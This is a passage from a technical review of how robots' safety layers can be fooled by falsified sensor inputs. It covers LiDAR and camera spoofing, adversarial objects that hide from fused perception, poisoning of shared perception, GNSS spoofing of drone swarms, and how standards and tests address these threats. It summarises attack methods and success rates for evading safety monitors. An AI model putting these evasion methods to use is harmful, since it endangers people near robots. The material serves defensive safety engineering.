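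The method requires that the robot can still work out its full state after losing any $s$ sensors, a property called *$s$-sparse observability*. The test drone had eight measurements, two of position and two of speed along each of two horizontal axes. It could lose any one of them and still work out its state, so the filter tolerates one attacked measurement and checks eight groups of seven. The filter could not tolerate two, because if an attacker falsified both position measurements along the same axis, the speed readings would show how far the drone had moved but not where it had started.

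The filter doesn't always identify the false sensor. Suppose one position measurement reads 1.0 m and the other 2.5 m. If both change at the measured speed, the filter can't rule out either. With a boundary at 3 m, the drone has to behave as if the boundary might be only half a metre away. A reading that freezes while the drone moves is easier to reject, because it soon conflicts with the measured speed.

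Noisier sensors require a higher noise limit, $d_{\max}$. This makes the filter more conservative, because each possible state becomes a region whose size grows with $d_{\max}$. If an uncompromised sensor's noise exceeds the limit, the filter may discard the only group that contains the true state.

The researchers flew a Holybro X500 drone around a square course. It had to stay within 3 m of the centre along each axis, and the course came within 20 cm of that boundary. They falsified one position measurement in four ways:

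| False measurement | Ordinary filter in flight | With the Secure Safety Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at one value | Left the safe area | Returned and stayed inside |
| Random noise added | Stayed inside | Stayed inside |
| Reduced to a quarter of the true value | Left the safe area | Returned and stayed inside |
| Shifted by 1.5 m | Left the safe area | Returned, but kept farther from one side |

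The last result fits the example with two possible positions. In simulation, where the shift was 0.5 m and the safe area was larger, the ordinary filter kept the drone inside it.

These flights tested the filter's calculations but did not test whether its sensors were independent. The drone carried two flight controllers with separate sensors, but for these tests the second set of measurements was a software copy of the first, and the researchers altered one of the two sets. A false satellite signal that reached both receivers would have violated the assumption that only one measurement was wrong. The researchers plan to test separate estimators and physical attacks.

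The mathematical guarantee also assumes that a safe action always exists. Like other filters that plan for every possible state, this one may not find one, and under some attacks no action can remove the risk. In the experiments, the drone would then receive a command to stop. The filter relies on a linear model of how the drone responds to commands. This works better for a fixed boundary than for a person, because the model does not predict how a person will move next.

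### Evidence for cross-checks between sensor types

Nagata and colleagues tested a simpler cross-check against their own LiDAR attack. Their defence compares the direction and speed of travel from LiDAR scan matching with an estimate from inertial sensors, which the false points do not affect. When the two differ too much, the robot discards the LiDAR estimate and navigates by the inertial one until the attack ends. In simulation, 96% of the defence's alarms were correct and it detected 97% of the errors.

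Two programs failed indoors despite having an inertial sensor. They combined its data with the LiDAR data into one estimate, so strong false LiDAR data could outweigh the inertial data. The defence keeps the two sources separate and compares them. Adding a sensor to a combined estimate therefore gives much less protection than using it as a separate check.

This defence has weaknesses. An inertial estimate drifts, as it did on Rober and colleagues' walking robot, so it can replace LiDAR only for a limited time. Nagata and colleagues also found it hard to choose the alarm settings for an unknown route. Cross-checks, like residual alarms, can miss slow drift. According to *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025), drone detectors that look for inconsistencies between sensors don't raise an alarm until the drift is large enough to affect the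 state estimate.

A different kind of sensor can also expose false objects. Yahia and colleagues propose checking LiDAR detections with a thermal camera, which would measure only the background temperature where a mirror has created a phantom. They also warn against discarding every object that only one sensor detects. In the dark, an ordinary camera may miss a real obstacle that LiDAR detects, and a safety layer that accepted only objects detected by both would discard that obstacle.

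### Attacks that mislead several sensors

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested the assumption that an attacker cannot mislead a camera and LiDAR at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, they altered the shape of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, so that driving software that combined the two sensors would fail to detect them. One shape affected both sensors, so the attack needed no synchronised equipment.

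The altered objects evaded detection in more than 90% of cases in tests based on recorded driving scenes. A 3D-printed version evaded detection by a real vehicle-mounted LiDAR in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature setup with both sensors, the attack succeeded 85% to 90% of the time. In a driving simulator, the car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

This is strong evidence of a common-cause failure in perception, but it has limits. The attacker knew the fusion software in detail, although objects designed for one program also fooled others about 75% of the time. The attack hid only the printed object, not a person standing nearby. A separate emergency brake with radar or ultrasonic sensors might have stopped the car, but Cao and colleagues point out that such brakes are imperfect.

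Radar does not remove the problem entirely. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes a later attack in which one object misled a camera, LiDAR and radar together. According to Guesmi and Shafique, such objects could hide another vehicle, which is closer to the danger of hiding a person.

An attack may not need to target every sensor. Guesmi and Shafique also describe an attack on LiDAR alone that deceived systems combining LiDAR with a camera. The false LiDAR data remained consistent with the unchanged camera image, so the way the software used the image didn't expose the error.

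*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, distinguishes early fusion, which merges raw or lightly processed sensor data before detecting objects, from late fusion, which detects objects separately for each sensor and then combines the results. Late fusion lets a safety layer react when either detector finds a person. If the safety layer accepts only objects that both detectors find, an attacker can hide someone by fooling just one of them. Only a few of the 48 studies attacked combined sensing, so there is much less evidence about it than about single sensors.

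False agreement between sensors can also make a robot detect an object that is not there. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) digitally added matching camera and LiDAR data for nonexistent cars and pedestrians, with the aim of causing sudden braking. The perception system reported the phantom in 342 of 400 scenes, or 85.5%. Khan and Hasan copied the objects from real scenes and assumed that an attacker could reproduce both signals precisely, so the figure does not measure how often a physical attack would work.

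*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) similarly concludes that checking satellite position against LiDAR and radar works if the attacker changes only the satellite signal, but fails if the attacker can also tamper with those sensors. The paper recommends sensors with independent attack surfaces, or hardware that can prove the sensors' output hasn't been altered.

### Help from other robots and fixed sensors

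A sensor elsewhere in the room can detect a person whom the robot's camera misses. In *collaborative perception*, robots or vehicles share raw data, neural-network features or lists of detected objects. Sharing lets them detect objects around corners, but it also lets an attacker act without being near the robot. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) notes that when vehicles share object lists, a malicious participant can add or change entries.

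Li, Fang and colleagues, in *Among Us*, propose a defence called ROBOSAC. A vehicle first detects objects alone, then repeats the detection with data from a random group of teammates. If the results differ too much, it tries another group. In a test with five teammates, one of them malicious, the vehicle tried up to seven groups for each frame. Average precision, a detection score on which 100 is perfect, changed as follows:

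| Data used | Average precision |
|---|---|
| The vehicle's own data only | 63.5 |
| Shared data, including the attacker's | 39.7 |
| Shared data checked by ROBOSAC | 77.3 |
| Shared data from three honest teammates | 78.0 |

Sharing without checks was worse than not sharing, but adding the checks recovered nearly all the benefit. The defence relies on an attack changing the results substantially, however, and removing one person from an otherwise accurate scene might change them too little to trigger a rejection. The comparison also starts from the vehicle's own view, which an attacker may have corrupted. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) treats even the vehicle's own data as untrusted.

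An attacker can also turn such checks against honest participants. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical object that one vehicle fails to detect but others detect from different angles. Every vehicle accurately reports what it detects, but the defence classes the one that disagrees as untrustworthy and reduces or removes its influence. This happened in up to 87.76% of test scenarios, depending on the defence. The group then loses that vehicle's data, including its detection of any person whom only it can see.

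Making a check more sensitive helps it catch subtle false reports but also makes this attack easier. Liu and colleagues propose leaving disputed areas out of the trust calculation, which reduced the attack's success by between 35% and 100%. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) instead tracks trust separately for each robot and object, so one disputed object need not discredit everything else a robot reports.

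A group can also agree and still be wrong. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, simulated a false satellite signal that slowly shifted the reported position of every drone in a swarm by the same amount $b$. The distances between the reported positions $z_i$ and $z_j$ did not change:

$$\|(z_i+b)-(z_j+b)\| = \|z_i-z_j\|$$

A detector that compared the drones with one another flagged the attack only 1.7% of the time, below the 5% false-alarm rate it was set to. Adding drones would not have helped, because they all depended on the same kind of signal. The remedy was to give some drones a reference that did not depend on satellites, such as a fixed radio beacon or a landmark visible to a camera. When the satellite-derived positions were off by about 10 m, this recovered the other drones' positions with a median error of 0.39 m.

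The references can fail together too. In one simulation, shared errors in 10% of cases reduced the detection rate from 100% to 17%. A fixed sensor in a robot cell also needs to be checked for weaknesses it shares with the robot's own sensing. A ceiling camera that feeds the same person detector as the robot's camera adds a new viewpoint but keeps the detector's weaknesses, while a light curtain relies on neither the camera nor the detector.

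### Responding when sources disagree

If its sensors disagree, a fixed arm can stop and hold still, whichever one is right. Ding and colleagues call machines that become safe when they lose power *fail-passive*. A walking humanoid is not fail-passive, because cutting its power makes it fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

In Ding and colleagues' test cell, a light curtain guards the open side of a Unitree G1 humanoid's workspace. When someone crosses it, a safety controller sends a wireless command, and the robot stops and stays standing with its motors powered. Tampering with the robot's cameras would not affect the light curtain. But the stop still depends on the robot's balancing software, which runs on a computer without a safety rating. Ding and colleagues also gave the robot its own LiDAR-based stop but left it out of their safety case, partly because they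 had not established its independence.

A humanoid also needs a way to predict whether it can stop without falling. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained one controller to stop the robot and two networks to predict whether the stop would succeed. If either network predicts failure, the robot relaxes its joints and damps its fall. In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states, and most of the difficulty was at higher speeds.

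The two networks guard against each other's mistakes, but they read the same joint and motion sensors. A false gyroscope reading could mislead both, so their agreement is not independent evidence. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends keeping the robot in states from which it can stop safely at any time. In practice, a humanoid could slow down at the first sign of disagreement, while a safe stop is still easy.

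A drone has to keep flying until it can land, and even hovering requires some estimate of its motion. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) describes a controller that returns the drone to a safe height after detecting an attack. If the controller can identify the false sensor, it continues with the others. If it can't trust any of them, it predicts the drone's motion from a physical model. Recovery was more accurate with the remaining sensors than with the model alone, so identifying the false sensor matters more for a drone than for an arm that can stop.

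Stopping at every disagreement also gives an attacker an easy way to halt the robot. The attacker can use a mirror to create a phantom obstacle, or change an image to trigger a gate on predicted futures. In Ding and colleagues' cell, an operator has to reset the system after every stop, so repeated false alarms could keep the robot idle. Staff might also be tempted to switch the check off.

For many robots, a graded response would reduce that risk. The robot could limit its speed according to the nearest plausible distance, stop only if that distance requires it, and report the disagreement so that someone checks the sensors. If one sensor reads 1.0 m and another 4.0 m, the robot in the voting example would continue at 0.5 m/s instead of halting. An attacker could still slow it down, or stop it with a reading below 0.5 m, but could not make it speed up without falsifying every source.

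## Testing and certifying the safety layer's inputs

Before a manufacturer can sell a robot that works near people, it has to show that the safety layer does its job. Most of the methods for this come from *functional safety*, the branch of engineering that keeps protective functions working when equipment fails. It deals with random faults and design errors. Random faults happen when parts break or wear out, so engineers can estimate how often to expect them. A design error, such as a software mistake, is there from the start and causes a failure whenever certain conditions arise. It has no meaningful failure rate, so engineers try to prevent it through careful development, review and testing.

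ISO 13849, a widely used standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions from performance level a to e. Level d means an average of between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million hours, but that rate can be almost irrelevant when an attacker is causing the failures.

### What an attacker does to a failure rate

Suppose a person detector fails dangerously once in a million hours, or about once in 114 years of continuous use. A company running 1,000 robots with this detector would expect one failure every six weeks, usually when nobody is in danger. But if someone finds a pattern that hides people from the detector, it may work on every robot with the same software, and the attacker can use it when a person is standing next to a robot's arm.

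In principle, engineers could add attacks to the failure rate:

$$\lambda_{\text{total}} = \lambda_{\text{fault}} + \lambda_{\text{attempt}}\;p$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{attempt}}$ is how often someone attempts an attack and $p$ is the chance that the attempt succeeds. One attempt every ten years with a 50% chance of success would add 5.7 dangerous failures per million hours, nearly six times the rate from faults. But nobody has a sound way to estimate $\lambda_{\text{attempt}}$. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft European standard on protecting machines against tampering, states that the probability of a malicious attempt "cannot be predicted". Designers can only assess what a successful attempt would do to the safety functions.

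Random testing can also miss the rare scenes that an attacker would use. If a detector misses people in one scene out of 10,000, a test with 1,000 randomly chosen scenes has about a 90% chance of including none of the scenes where it fails. The detector is reliable in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for a scene where it fails and can recreate that scene every day.

Self-tests also don't help much, because no component has failed. When someone wears a shirt with a pattern that fools the safety monitor, the camera still works and the network still runs as its developers intended. The attack is closest to a design error that someone triggers on purpose.

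### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), an industry position paper, asked for a delay out of concern that companies and authorities might interpret some requirements differently. The date still stands, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an August article from a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, and RISE's *Webinar*, an event page from a Swedish research institute.

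Several of the Regulation's requirements bear on false inputs, though the wording leaves room for interpretation:

| Requirement | Bearing on a false input |
|---|---|
| Adequate protection of safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption | Covers measurements that an attacker rewrites inside the system |
| Control systems that withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" | Could also cover a printed pattern or a laser |
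| Protective devices that are not easy to bypass | Could cover clothing that hides its wearer |
| A stop, or no start, if part of a protective device fails or is missing | Does not help when every part works |
| Documentation of the capabilities, limits and testing of safety operations that sensor data controls | Calls for an account of the testing, but not for any particular test |

What the requirement covers depends largely on the word "foreseeable". Once researchers have published a pattern that hides people from a common detector, a manufacturer using that detector would find it hard to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. But the requirement also applies only "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", so a fenced factory cell may need less protection than a shop floor open to the public.

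The Regulation also says that an outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A detector whose network stays fixed after training may fall outside that category. Devices that detect the presence of people are in a separate category, where the manufacturer can assess its own product if it follows recognised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

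The Regulation does not cover most of the machines in the published attacks. It excludes motor vehicles, research machines built for temporary laboratory use, and aircraft to the extent that aviation law sets the same safety requirements. It normally covers industrial arms and warehouse robots, the machines for which there is the least evidence about attacks.

### Protection against tampering

The CENELEC draft, EN 50742, is meant to give manufacturers a practical way to meet the tampering requirements. The designer first does an ordinary risk assessment, then a threat assessment. The designer then removes weaknesses that could lead to a hazard, for example by disabling a connection that only the developers needed, and reduces the rest. If any remain, the instructions must explain what the user has to do, such as keeping the machine off untrusted networks. Manufacturers can instead follow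 IEC 62443, an established series of industrial cybersecurity standards. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, EN 50742 has reached its final draft.

The December 2025 draft defines corruption as an "accidental or illegitimate modification of machinery data" that could create a hazard. Arnström and Teixeira's attack fits this definition because it rewrites measurements on their way to the observer. An adversarial shirt does not seem to fit, because the camera accurately records the person wearing it and no data in the machine is modified. The draft also leaves the functional safety of control systems to other standards, which don't usually account for attackers. A manufacturer could therefore secure every cable and software update and still sell a robot that a printed pattern can fool.

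The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, also covers cybersecurity where it affects robot safety. ANSI, the US standards institute, lists this among the main changes, along with clearer functional safety requirements and two classes of robot for setting those requirements. WSPS, a Canadian safety association, includes cybersecurity threat assessments in its training session *New ISO 10218:2025*. Neither summary mentions tests with adversarial scenes.

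Two IEC documents deal with the sensors themselves. IEC 61496 covers devices that detect people without contact, such as light curtains and laser scanners. IEC TS 62998 covers safety-related sensors for protecting people more broadly. Like ISO 13849, they belong to functional safety. They mainly address whether a sensor detects people dependably and responds properly to faults, rather than whether someone can deliberately deceive it.

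### Adversarial inputs in the AI rules

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, addresses the problem more directly. The European Commission's *Article 15*, an online edition of the Act's rules on robustness and cybersecurity, requires measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", but only "where appropriate". It doesn't prescribe a test, but the Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and relate them to machine-learning research, partly to inform those methods.

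In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation so that machinery manufacturers would not face two overlapping sets of technical rules. The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP points out that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until then, the Machinery Regulation requires resistance to foreseeable malicious attempts but does not mention adversarial examples.

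None of these EU laws prescribes a test with adversarial scenes. A careful manufacturer may decide from its threat assessment that it needs one, but it would have to design the test itself.

### What a useful test measures

A detector's accuracy is a poor guide to safety because it doesn't show how the misses are distributed. Suppose a detector finds people in 99% of images, at 30 images per second. If its misses are single images scattered at random, each one delays a stop by about 33 milliseconds, during which an arm moving at 1.41 m/s travels less than 5 cm. Another detector, also 99% accurate, might miss everyone who crouches. If one person in 100 crouches while approaching, the robot doesn't react to that person at all. Only a test with a moving robot and a dummy in place of the person would show how much the misses affect the robot's ability to stop in time.

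Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that judge a monitor by its effect on the whole system. Let $S$ be an average safety score and $M$ an average score for getting the task done:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{safety gain} &= S_{\text{monitored}} - S_{\text{unmonitored}}\\
\text{residual hazard} &= S_{\text{perfect}} - S_{\text{monitored}}\\
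\text{availability cost} &= M_{\text{unmonitored}} - M_{\text{monitored}}
\end{aligned}$$

$S_{\text{perfect}}$ is the score the system would reach if its perception never made a mistake. Missed hazards increase the residual hazard, and needless stops increase the availability cost.

The same arithmetic works for a safety filter. In Wilkinson and colleagues' tasks with varied target objects, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 26.8% to 94.2%, a safety gain of 67.4 percentage points. Task success fell from 49.5% to 39.0%, an availability loss of 10.5 points. If perfect perception would have prevented every collision, the residual hazard is the remaining 5.8 points.

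Guerin and colleagues designed the scores to reflect the consequences of errors. Missing a pedestrian on the pavement is less serious than missing one in front of the car, but accuracy weights both errors equally. A false alarm can also be dangerous, for example if it makes a drone land in a worse place. They applied the measures to image classification, drone landing and driving, and found that different scoring choices changed how good a monitor appeared. They also warn that a result holds only for the model and operating conditions tested.

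All three measures are averages, weighted by how often each situation occurs. This suits ordinary errors but hides attacks, because a scene that almost never occurs by chance contributes almost nothing to the average. A security test needs the worst result among the attacks $A$ that it allows:

$$\text{residual hazard under attack} = \max_{a\in A}\,\big(S_{\text{perfect}} - S_{\text{monitored}}(a)\big)$$

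Testers can't try every attack, so the worst one they find sets only a lower bound on the true worst case. How close they get depends on how hard they search, and especially on whether they design their attacks with the defence in mind. Zhang and colleagues' clothing tests showed that a defence can look strong only because the attacks used to test it weren't designed to beat it.

An invented example shows why a test should include several conditions. A robot makes 100 approaches that should trigger a stop and 100 that should not:

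| Input to the safety layer | Missed hazards | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 |
| Random errors | 3 | 9 |
| Attack that ignores the defence | 6 | 7 |
| Attack that allows for the defence | 41 | 2 |

Leaving out the last row would make the safety layer look robust. The row with random errors matters too, because it shows how much of the damage any disturbance of that size would cause. Needless stops are worth recording even when there are few of them. Here, the strongest attack makes dangerous scenes look safe, so it causes no extra stops that might alert the staff.

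Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. If the monitor misses no hazards in ten approaches, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 approaches without a miss, and the limit applies only to the attack tested.

### The SPARK stress tests

*Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, published in May 2026, follows part of this approach. SPARK is a benchmark for humanoid safety filters, and the researchers used one of its simulated cases, in which a Unitree G1 has to reach a goal among stationary obstacles. They falsified only the distances that the filters received, just before each filter calculated its limits. The simulated world stayed the same, so any extra collisions came from the falsified distances.

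The study compared six filters over three runs each, using accurate distances. The sliding-mode filter (SMA), which reacts when the robot nears the edge of the safe region, had the fewest collision steps (simulation steps in which the robot overlapped an obstacle). The potential-field filter (PFM), which pushes the robot away from obstacles, had the most but brought the arm closest to its goal.

The order changed once the researchers made the conditions harder. They first added more obstacles, without falsifying anything. Of the five filters in this test, SSA and SSS are two related methods that try to keep the robot inside a set of safe states:

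| Filter | Collision steps, 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| SMA | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| SSS | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| SSA | 166 | 314 | 294 |
| PFM | 0 | 258 | 646 |

The control barrier function (CBF) filter did best with 15 obstacles, and SMA did best with 30. PFM had no collisions with 15 obstacles but by far the most with 30.

The researchers then tested the filters with false distance inputs. When they added random noise to the distances, PFM got sharply worse at low and medium levels, while CBF and SSS stayed fairly stable. When they delayed the distances by up to ten simulation steps, PFM had the fewest collision steps and SSA had the most at the longest delay. A buyer who chose a filter from the noise test alone would have rejected PFM, the filter that coped best with delay.

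The exact order is less certain than the fact that it changed. Three of the five filters had fewer collision steps with 30 obstacles than with 15, which suggests that chance played a large part. Runs often took several hours, so the researchers could do only a few, and they call the noise and delay results preliminary. A count of collision steps also can't distinguish one long contact from many short ones.

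Despite its title, the paper is even weaker as evidence about attacks. The noise was random, and nobody searched for the errors that would cause the most collisions. The delay test was also mild, because the obstacles stood still and old distances were wrong only because the robot itself had moved. A person walking towards the robot would increase the error.

The tests also produced repeated "No Solution" messages, which suggest that a filter could not find an action that met all its constraints. The researchers did not count these messages. A certification test should count them, because the robot might then stop needlessly or move without protection. The researchers measured lost performance as the average distance between the arm and the goal, which doesn't show how often the robot stopped needlessly.

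### A record of safety inputs

To design such tests, a manufacturer must know what each safety function depends on. This information is usually recorded in a *safety case*, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence and a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a defined use. They recommend checking its assumptions while the system runs, logging any violation, and deciding in advance how to respond.

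For the safety layer, this could take the form of a short record for each input. The following entries are invented, for an arm whose policy uses a ceiling camera:

| Safety input | Source | Shared with the policy | Assumed error bound | Response if the bound fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person entering the cell | Light curtain | Nothing | Detects every crossing within 0.03 s | Stop until an operator resets it |
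| Distance to the person | Radar | Computer network | 0.10 m | Use the shorter of the radar and camera distances |
| Position of the person | Ceiling camera and person detector | Camera, but not the detector | 0.15 m if detected, none if missed | Slow to a speed at which contact is safe |
| Joint positions | Encoders | Encoders | 0.1 degrees | Stop and apply the brakes |

The most important entry is "none if missed", because it means the designer can't rely on the camera as the only protection. The record should also give the source of each bound, because a bound based on ordinary sensor noise is not evidence of what an attacker can do.

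The responses in the last column work only if something detects that the bound has failed. If the camera gives a false distance that looks normal, the robot won't slow down unless the radar contradicts it. So each response needs a trigger that doesn't depend on the suspect input, and a test that falsifies that input and checks whether the robot responds.

The column on sharing helps find a possible common-cause failure. In this cell, a test should falsify the ceiling camera's image for both the policy and the person detector at once, then count missed hazards. It should do the same for the network that carries the radar data.

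The manufacturer has to update the record when the robot changes. If an update lets the policy use the radar as well, the radar is no longer independent of the policy, even though the safety layer's software stays the same. A new person detector needs a new error bound, even if its average accuracy is higher. The European Union rules already require a machine to identify its installed safety software and keep evidence of changes to it, which would prompt the manufacturer to review the record.

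Those rules also require some autonomous machines to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. How useful this data is after an accident will depend on what the manufacturer chooses to log. A log that shows only the filter's estimate and its approval would look normal after a successful attack. If the log also includes the separate camera and radar readings, investigators can check whether the two sensors disagreed.
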